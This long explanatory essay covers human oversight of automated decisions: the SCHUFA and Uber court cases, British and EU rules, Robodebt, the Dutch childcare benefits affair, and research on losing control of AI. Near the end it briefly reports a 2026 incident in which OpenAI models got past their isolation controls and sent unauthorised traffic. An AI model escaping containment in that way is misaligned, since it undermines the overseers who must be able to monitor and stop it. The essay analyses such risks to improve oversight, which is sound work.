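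However, the evidence that scores influenced lenders was thin. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score might have refused many of them anyway after finding the same unpaid debts in their files. Similarly, the Dane County judge usually agreed with the bail formula even without seeing its recommendation. To measure a score's influence, a court would need to know how the bank treats similar applicants with different scores or none. It is also unclear how much a lender must rely on a score before it does so "strongly". A lender that approves one low-scoring applicant in ten could argue that the score doesn't determine its decisions.

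### Uber's fraud reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to examine how Uber's reviewers worked, because Uber said that its staff had made the disputed decisions. The SCHUFA case did not require such an examination.

Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, the company argued that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said its internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond those the software supplied. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court of first instance accepted this as human intervention, but the appeal court overturned that finding, as the barristers'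 chambers Fountain Court reports.

Two reviewers can be much better than one, but only if they work independently. Suppose each recognises 40% of false accusations and either can block a closure. Together they would stop 64% (1 − 0.6²). If both look at the same warning from the software and make the same mistakes, they would stop only 40%.

The appeal court found that Uber had not shown its review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" for three of the drivers. Accounts of the judgment mention several facts that counted against the company:

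- Uber's own privacy statement said that it made automated decisions when it deactivated users for fraud, and its messages to the drivers named no specific conduct (Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, sets out both points).
- Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side.
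- The reviewers worked in Kraków, far from the drivers, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by the group that brought the cases, quotes the court on this.
- There were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and then decided whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

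The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible.

An interview is reasonable evidence, because a driver can tell a reviewer things that are not in the software's data. But it does not show that anything the driver said could have changed the outcome, and a company could respond to the ruling by holding a five-minute call before every closure. The finding about the other three drivers rests on Uber's failure to prove that people were involved, so it does not show how often the risk team was wrong.

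The fourth driver also lost the claim to information about the decision. Metikoš explains that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, and criticises this because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian data-protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has since added a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk uses of AI, which also covers decisions that a person makes based on the AI's output.

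Two linked rulings concerned the software that Uber and Ola used to manage drivers' work. In 2021 the lower court found that drivers had failed to prove a significant effect from the systems that assigned them trips. It treated Ola's automatic penalties and deductions differently, as EU Law Analysis (2021) reports. The appeal court went further, ordering Ola to explain its "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles and finding that Uber's pricing system affects drivers considerably. According to Worker Info Exchange, the court reasoned that Uber applies the system to every trip, so its successive decisions together determine a driver's income. Price changes that would hardly be significant on one fare can therefore become significant when they apply to every fare.

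### The British test since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They do not apply to earlier decisions.

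Failing the test also has different consequences in Britain than in the EU. British organisations can generally let software make significant decisions, provided they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, as describing a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

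This gives a company less reason to pretend that a person decided, since it can admit that the decision was automated and offer the safeguards. But human review may then come only after the decision, and only if someone asks for it, so a rejected job applicant who is too discouraged to object may never get it.

The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined, although ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count. The regulator, the ICO, sets out its interpretation in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published in March as a draft for consultation. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the main requirements are that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. These requirements would exclude a reviewer who arrives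 too late or has no power, but they don't ensure that a reviewer who meets them will recognise a bad recommendation.

In recruitment, whether a human really decided can depend on which decision one examines. *AI and recruitment*, an article by the law firm Edwin Coe, calls software that screens CVs or ranks candidates a textbook example of automated decision-making. Suppose such a tool cuts 500 applicants to 20, and a manager carefully interviews all 20. The manager has made a real decision only about those 20, because the tool rejected the other 480 without human involvement. Employers may not see it this way, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

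The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If an officer could have intervened in 1,000 decisions but never looked at one, all of them would meet this standard, although none would have had meaningful human involvement.

### Officials who follow recommendations

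British public bodies also have an older duty, which applies whether or not a decision is automated. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords held that decision-makers must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. Officials who adopt an AI recommendation without finding out what it is based on, or how reliable it is for that kind of case, may breach this duty even if they have full authority to reject the recommendation.

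The duty is not very demanding. Courts mostly let public bodies decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable body would have considered the inquiries made sufficient. An official who has good evidence that a system is accurate does not have to redo its work in every case.

*Bridges* (2020) applied a related duty to the system itself. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds, with officers checking each match before acting on it. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never properly investigated whether the software was biased by race or sex. The officers' checks did not make up for this. An officer who compares two faces can reject a false match but can't tell from one comparison whether the software produces more false matches for women than for men.

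### Article 14 of the AI Act

The rules described so far apply to organisations that make decisions, but Article 14 of the AI Act applies mainly to the companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring. These companies must design the systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisations that use a high-risk system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

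These requirements are fairly close to the conditions of causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues describe. But Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee, and sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A developer could provide a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and reviewers could still approve nearly everything.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. While Article 14 does not apply to a system, people affected by the system's decisions must rely mainly on Article 22, which has applied since 2018.

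### Professionals who followed fair and unfair advice alike

All these rules assume that a competent person with real authority will improve decisions, or at least prevent the worst ones. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre casts doubt on this, because the hiring and lending professionals who took part followed the fair AI and the unfair one equally often.

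The researchers also held interviews and workshops. According to the EDPS, the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not the company had stated those interests openly. Neither a training certificate nor an override button would solve this problem, because it lies in the professionals' intentions.

These professionals had relevant experience and could reject any recommendation, so an inspector who checked only competence and authority would have approved both groups. They may not have been careless, because a recruiter who sees a low rating for one woman cannot tell whether a man with the same record would have received a higher one. Detecting that kind of bias requires comparing many applicants, which is a job for whoever monitors the system. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on individual review to prevent discrimination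 than against relying on it to catch faults visible in a single file, such as the missing family histories in Allegheny County.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers mistaken or too optimistic.

| Subject | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| The technology | The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
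| People and systems together | Automation does not influence human judgement. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Operators have the authority to decide. A person and a machine together do better. Operators have suitable means to override the system. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight makes up for the system's faults. |
| The people | Operators know what to do. They are able to do it. They have fitting intentions. |

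In 2020 the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts serious violence by partners. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations lowered accuracy when they came with simple, limited explanations.

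These examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The EDPS chose them to illustrate problems, and some of the assumptions sometimes hold. For instance, the Dane County judge did better than the bail formula on unnecessary cash bail. A law that relies on one of these assumptions may still work if someone checks whether the assumption holds in the workplace concerned.

When operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, under which the organisation treats the system as if it were acting alone. This resembles the CJEU's approach in SCHUFA, although the EDPS does not present its report as legal interpretation. The presumption would stop an organisation from relaxing its other safeguards just because someone signs off on each case.

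### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. An agency can still answer critics of a flawed system by pointing to the human reviewer, so the rule makes the system seem legitimate. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on the reviewer instead of the people who built or bought the software.

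Another of the EDPS's examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough knowledge of the system to challenge it confidently.

Green would move the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case and approve or reject it.

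His argument depends on two claims. One is that reviewers usually fail, which fits most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' bail study but not the Dane County judge. The other, which is much harder to test, is that agencies would use better systems, or fewer bad ones, if they could not point to a reviewer. Some agencies might drop a system they could no longer defend, while others might run the same system with nobody checking it.

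### Records, powers and liability

One reply to Green is that a legal duty can be useful even if the individual reviewer performs poorly. It obliges a company to keep records, gives regulators and the people affected a way to demand them, and makes the company liable if it cannot justify what it did. The three Uber drivers won because Uber could not show that its reviewers had done anything substantive, and they didn't have to prove that a better reviewer would have cleared them.

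In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023). In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French data-protection authority that worked on the case, says the fine covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator found no human intervention in these decisions. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

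Fines of this size give a company a strong reason to change its system, which an individual reviewer usually can't change. But they come late. The complaint that led to this fine, made on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, dates from 2020, and a driver who loses an income can't wait six years. Liability also works best when no human was involved. If a company can show that two trained employees looked at every case, a regulator has to find out whether their review made any difference, and Green's objection applies again if the regulator accepts the paperwork as proof that it did.

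Courts and regulators could ask for much better evidence than a description of the procedure.

| Evidence to demand | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' permissions, and what happened to staff who overrode the system | Whether they had real power to change a decision |
| The file as the reviewer saw it, with the times of review and of the decision taking effect | Whether they had enough information, early enough |
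| Reviewers' own judgements, recorded before they saw the system's output | How far the output changed their minds |
| Cases in which the affected person's account changed the result | Whether a hearing can make a difference |
| Results of tests with planted errors, both too harsh and too lenient | Whether reviewers notice bad outputs |
| Decisions compared across groups of similar applicants | Whether the system discriminates in ways a single file cannot reveal |

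The first two rows concern conditions for control, which a company can document without running an experiment. The other rows are evidence of how people use their power, which would have told us more about Uber's risk team than the protocols it was supposed to follow. The EDPS wants regular external audits that examine how much reviewers rely on the system, and it describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations disclose the results of tests of their human oversight.

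An organisation that makes thousands of decisions a day may prefer to review only a sample. Sampling can reveal faults for developers to fix, but the EDPS warns that the review often comes after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices. If a bank's staff check 200 of 10,000 automated refusals, no human has reviewed the other 9,800.

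## Two benefit systems that continued despite correct criticism

If the bank's staff find a fault in their sample of 200 refusals, they can reverse the ones they have read. But the same fault probably affects many of the other 9,800, and those refusals stand until someone repairs the system. The Australian and Dutch governments each took years to repair their systems for reclaiming benefits after critics had correctly explained what was wrong.

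### A year's income divided by 26

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Its software used a fixed rule, not machine learning, and anyone could check the calculation with a calculator. The delay in stopping the scheme therefore cannot be blamed on an AI model that nobody understood.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had only the total each employer had paid the person, often for a whole year. The software divided this total evenly among the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

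Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and lawfully claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The software averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the tax year, which gives her an income of A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she had no work. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight, and an income of A$1,000 would have reduced it to A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of those 13 fortnights. She receives a demand for A$5,200, and a 10% penalty could add A$520. She owes nothing, because the tax office's total and her own reports were both correct and the averaging created the debt.

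The method works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do not. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the department already compared tax and benefit records before Robodebt, but staff reviewed only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted the person, and if necessary the employer, before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the averaged figure themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would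 respond online.

About 60% of people in the 2015 pilots did not respond. The department still expanded the scheme in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### Early warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 omitted this warning and stated that no new legislation was needed.

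Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, explained to the responsible minister why averaging produced wrong debts.

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not legally establish a debt. He directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain.

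Other lawyers made the same argument. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses the Royal Commission's findings, describes a conference talk in July 2017 in which the barrister Peter Hanks made it publicly. A department lawyer emailed summaries to the chief counsel during the talk, and the head of the department had a summary that evening. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the advice but did not have it finalised or act on it.

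### Correcting a debt and keeping the rule

When the tribunal rejected a debt, the Department of Human Services generally followed the order in that case but kept averaging other people's income. It did not appeal against Carney's March 2017 decision. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the case public, because only the tribunal's higher level published its decisions. Without an appeal, most people with similar debts and many of the tribunal's other members had no way of learning about the ruling.

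The department considered itself free to continue because not every tribunal member agreed with Carney. Disagreement among members is a poor reason to avoid an appeal, since an appeal could settle the question. The department's lawyers had concluded that Carney's decision contained no legal error.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the appeals branch, admitted that she had not read the decision. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes her explanation that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. This explanation is less convincing because her branch had already picked out the important decisions, and she had sent the chief counsel a list of Robodebt cases that included Carney's.

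Individual appeals could not have kept up with the scheme. Even if all 13,000 of the tribunal's yearly decisions had concerned Robodebt, they would have covered less than one week of letters at the late-2016 rate. Many people never appealed, because the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount.

The department later protected the averaging rule by correcting a single debt. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department could not have ignored a ruling by that court on averaging. Rather than defend averaging and risk losing, it recalculated her debt from other evidence until it came to zero, hoping that the case would end. The court did not rule on the method.

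### An Ombudsman's report that helped the scheme continue

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, began examining Robodebt in January 2017. His office's announcement, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), reported problems with usability, transparency and planning. The Ombudsman also considered whether the scheme was lawful and pressed for the government's legal advice. But he decided not to question the legality of averaging in his report, which concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the legislation.

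The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then gave the Ombudsman a false explanation of why the advice no longer applied. Ministers and officials later cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was legal. Ben Green warns that human reviewers can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate, and in this case an outside investigator's report had the same effect.

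Something similar happened in March 2019, when the Ombudsman removed a section on legality from his draft follow-up report after the head of the Department of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". In the published version, he reported significant progress in carrying out the earlier recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019).

The government did change parts of the scheme in response to criticism. In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, required staff to take a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. This put a person into the process, but that person still applied an unlawful rule. In later versions of the scheme, the department used averaging for about 52% to 66% of debts, depending on the year.

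### The court case that ended averaging

In June 2019 Deanna Amato, another client of Victoria Legal Aid, brought a second case. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the department had used averaging to claim A$2,754 from her, sent its letters to an old address and then seized her tax refund.

The department had by then decided to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, about averaging, but took five months to send the request. On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of the advice until 29 October. On 8 November he told the department to stop, and on 19 November he announced that it would no longer claim debts based on averaging alone. The court was due to hear Amato's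 case two weeks later (Victoria Legal Aid, *Two weeks before legal challenge Australian Government rewinds robo-debt*, 2019), but the government conceded it.

The public halt came eight weeks after the Solicitor-General's advice, 32 months after Carney's decision, and about five years after the internal legal advice of 2014.

### Dutch parents and a model that gave no reasons

The Dutch childcare benefits affair did involve a learning system. Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 to 2020 the authority used a *risk classification model*, which scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Staff then checked high-scoring applications by hand.

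Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning it adjusted its scoring using examples of correct and incorrect applications. Staff who received a file were not told why the model had given it a high score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Staff who don't know why the model flagged an application can't judge whether the reason is good. If the model had flagged an application because a parent claimed 70 hours of childcare a week, an official who knew this could have compared the claim with the invoices. If it had flagged the application because the parent was not Dutch, there would have been nothing relevant to check, but an official who didn't know the reason might still have assumed that something was wrong.

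The model selected which families to check, but the amount they had to repay depended on how the tax authority interpreted the law. The authority took the law to require reclaiming the whole benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. A family that had received €10,000 and could not document a €500 payment might have to return all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this interpretation until October 2019. Dutch parents who argued that the demand was disproportionate usually lost, whereas Australians who challenged averaging at the tribunal could win and have their debts corrected.

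### What the Dutch inquiries found

In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), about 232 families who had used the same childcare agency. The tax authority suspected the agency of fraud and had stopped the families' benefits in 2014. The Ombudsman found this treatment disproportionately harsh and called for an apology and compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, had reached a similar conclusion in a March 2017 memo, but her superiors did not act on it.

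The Ombudsman was right about these families, but the report did not address the risk model. A fraud team had singled the families out by investigating their agency. Even if the authority had followed every recommendation immediately, the model could have kept selecting other parents, as it did for about three more years.

In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority had broken the law and discriminated against applicants by using nationality in the risk model until October 2018. The tax authority had also kept records of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it should have deleted in 2014. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

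In December 2020, the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The Dutch government resigned the following month. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), reached similarly broad conclusions and warned that such a scandal could happen again.

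### The scale and length of the two failures

The Australian figures in the table come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 433,000 faced unlawful demands, and about 381,000 of them paid | The authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims by 2025 |
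| Sums | A$1.763 billion demanded, A$751 million recovered | Demands often reached tens of thousands of euros per family |
| Early sound criticism | Internal advice in late 2014, tribunal decision in March 2017 | Internal memo in March 2017, Ombudsman's report in August 2017 |
| Halt | November 2019 | October 2019 for the requirement to repay everything, 2020 for the model |
| Delay after the tribunal's or Ombudsman's criticism | 32 months | 26 months for the repayment rule, about three years for the model |
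| Who could halt it | Ministers and department heads, or a court by ruling against averaging | Ministers and heads of the tax authority for the model, the Council of State for its reading of the law |

The Australian department used an unlawful method to demand money from all 433,000 people, but some of them had been overpaid and did owe money. When it recalculated their debts from proper records, a few owed as much as it had already taken, or more. The Dutch figure counts people whom the authorities accepted as victims after they applied for compensation, so it leaves out anyone who never applied. It also includes people harmed by the harsh repayment rules in general, and doesn't show how many of the victims the model had selected.

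### Compensation up to 2026

In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund debts based on averaging and cancel those that people had not yet paid. In 2021 a court approved a further A$112 million in compensation from a class action. The Royal Commission later uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

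The government settled the new claim, and in June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). They can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their case, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The Royal Commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide.

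According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. Some people will therefore be paid more than eight years after the halt.

The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for A$4.8 billion in savings, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the 2026 settlement.

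Each parent the Dutch authorities recognise as a victim receives at least €30,000, which comes to at least €1.2 billion for 40,000 parents. Parents with larger losses can claim more, but many have waited years for an assessment.

### Reforms aimed at the system

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the problem that correcting a single case may not correct the system that produced it. The commission recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions. It also proposed a common legal framework for automated government decisions, with published rules that outside experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit such systems.

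These measures would have made Carney's ruling much harder to ignore. A published ruling lets a lawyer with a similar client use the same argument, and an auditor could have tested averaging on people with irregular incomes before the first letter went out.

The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all the recommendations it counted, but was slow to carry some of them out. ACOSS complained in Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* that serious flaws remained in the benefits system. In March 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for a law on automated decisions in her statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

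The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. People can learn from a register that a model exists, but a benefits official could not have learned from it why a particular family had a high score.

### Automation, officials and ministers

The Royal Commission called the removal of human involvement from the early version of Robodebt a key factor in the harm. Automation made it easy to pursue people on weak evidence, and the department went from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week. An officer who had to phone an employer about each case would often have found that the person had worked for only part of the year.

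However, averaging was unlawful with or without automation. Staff applied it by hand in a version of the scheme that began in July 2015, before the online system existed, and adding a manual step in 2017 did not make it lawful. The same software could have done far less damage if the department had used it only to choose files for a proper review. Officials and ministers chose a method that produced false debts, and automation greatly increased the number of people who received them.

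People also kept the scheme going after its faults became clear. The Royal Commission found that in January 2017 the department's head stopped staff from preparing legal advice, out of concern that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. According to the Commission, he knew that officials had earlier thought new legislation was necessary, and did not ask why the proposal now indicated that none was needed. Morrison has rejected the findings against him. Beach called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and blamed ministers and public servants.

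The Dutch model probably caused a smaller share of the harm in its case than Robodebt's software did in Australia. It influenced which parents the tax authority suspected, and its use of nationality was discriminatory in itself. But if the authority had chosen files at random, the parents it selected would still have faced demands to repay everything over a small gap in their paperwork. That part of the harm came from the authority's interpretation of the law and the judges who upheld it.

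### Delay or loss of control

Ministers and senior officials in both governments could always have stopped their systems, but for years they did not. Robert ended income averaging with an instruction to his department, and no technical obstacle had prevented his predecessors from doing the same. The department had already suspended averaging for some unfinished reviews between February and August 2017. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, many of these ministers and officials had causal power but lacked fitting intentions, and some lacked information because others had withheld it.

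The critics, by contrast, had some control over individual cases but almost none over the system. Carney understood the fault and wanted to correct it, but he could change only the debts that came before him. A Dutch official who doubted a high score could at most clear that one family.

Criticism still helped stop both systems. One of Carney's later articles and another tribunal decision prompted the request for advice from Clayton Utz. That advice had no effect, but the court cases brought by Masterton and Amato led the department to consult the Solicitor-General and then to stop averaging. In the Netherlands, persistent work by lawyers, journalists and members of parliament led to the inquiries. These cases are therefore much better evidence of harmful delay than of a permanent loss of control. They also cannot show how often correct criticism fails altogether, because a faulty system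 that nobody has exposed would not appear among such examples.

Critics are sometimes wrong, so an agency can't be expected to shut down a programme every time a tribunal member or lawyer says it is unlawful. But it could be required either to appeal within a fixed time against any ruling that rejects its general method, or to stop using the method. In 2017, such a rule would have forced the Department of Human Services to defend averaging in public or abandon it.

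## The arguments that control can be lost while critique remains possible

The critics of the Australian and Dutch benefit systems eventually had an effect. Several researchers have argued that people could keep criticising AI systems accurately and still change nothing, because finding a fault takes different abilities from removing it. They describe five obstacles: critics may have no way to intervene, nobody may have the authority to stop the system, the system may have already selected the options, there may be too many decisions to check, or people may depend on the system too much to switch it off.

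People can criticize a decision they cannot control. An airline passenger, for example, can correctly observe that the pilot is flying to the wrong city but cannot change the plane's course. It is harder to determine whether AI makes this situation common or lasting, and whether people in it have lost control or have only left it to somebody else.

### An accurate thermometer and a broken boiler

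*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Outcomes that are certain to happen anyway don't count as goals, so a person who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise. Achieving a goal in a changing environment takes a loop of *sensing*, *decision-making* and *intervention*. A heating system, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the boiler on or off and measures again. Control also requires the ability to set and change goals, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and parts that do not work against each other.

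The loop gives a simple argument about AI:

1. People control an outcome only if they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
2. Critique supplies sensing, and sometimes a proposed decision, but not intervention.
3. People can therefore criticise an AI system correctly after they have lost control of the outcome.

If the boiler breaks in January, the thermometer will still show accurately that the room is at 9°C.

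Intervention can fail even when the equipment works. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A boiler may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have settings that never let it run at full power. Similarly, a bank may have a reliable way to switch off its scoring software but managers who would never use it. Intervention can also come too late, as when a doctor prescribes the right antibiotic but the patient doesn't receive it in time.

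Critique may also be a poor way to detect an AI system's faults. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that cuts routes using timetable-app data that under-represents elderly passengers. An organisation that learns about its AI system's faults only from complaints has a similar problem, because it hears mostly from people with the time and confidence to complain.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is about critics acting alone. A newspaper can't halt a welfare system, but its reporting can provide the sensing in a larger control loop in which parliament decides and a ministry intervenes. Chin and colleagues themselves stress that control depends on who is meant to have it and at what level. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how its drivers steer. Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Di Nucci's "control paradox", in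 which an organisation must give up some control over details to keep control of its larger aims.

The control-loop argument therefore shows that critique is not enough for control. To show that people are losing control to AI, it would also need evidence that critics' findings no longer reach anyone who can act on them, or arrive too late.

### The power to say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations give control away rather than having AI take it from them. They do so "one delegation at a time" until nobody is in a position to object. By the paper's definition, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. These people must also be accountable if they fail to do so.

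Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires someone with the power to stop a harmful action in time, and that warning, auditing and publishing do not give anyone that power. A society could therefore have excellent critics of AI but no control over it. They think outside evaluators are close to this position now, because in most AI laboratories evaluators can ask questions, warn or publish but can't stop anything.

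They distinguish *technical control*, meaning that someone could monitor or stop the system, from *institutional control*, meaning that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A fast off switch provides only technical control. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May, but authority to stop the models would have been of little use to them then, because they did not understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July.

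Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company that builds or uses advanced AI to say publicly who can stop it. An acceptable answer must name a person, give a date and a number that outsiders can measure, and describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stop should admit it. They call an untested stop authority "a claim, not a fact". This is a reasonable standard of evidence, though an untested stop may still work.

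They also warn against using the number of stops as a score. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was necessary. Companies could manipulate this number too, for instance by encouraging trivial objections and accepting them. An auditor would have to check which decisions changed, and whether the challenge came before the decision or was only added to the file afterwards.

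One reply is that people without the authority to order a stop often get decisions changed by persuading or embarrassing those who have it. Rosenbacke and colleagues can accept this, since they first ask companies only to publish who holds which powers. They want contracts that let an outsider order a stop to follow, and then laws. But if persuasion regularly works in time, critique has more power than they allow.

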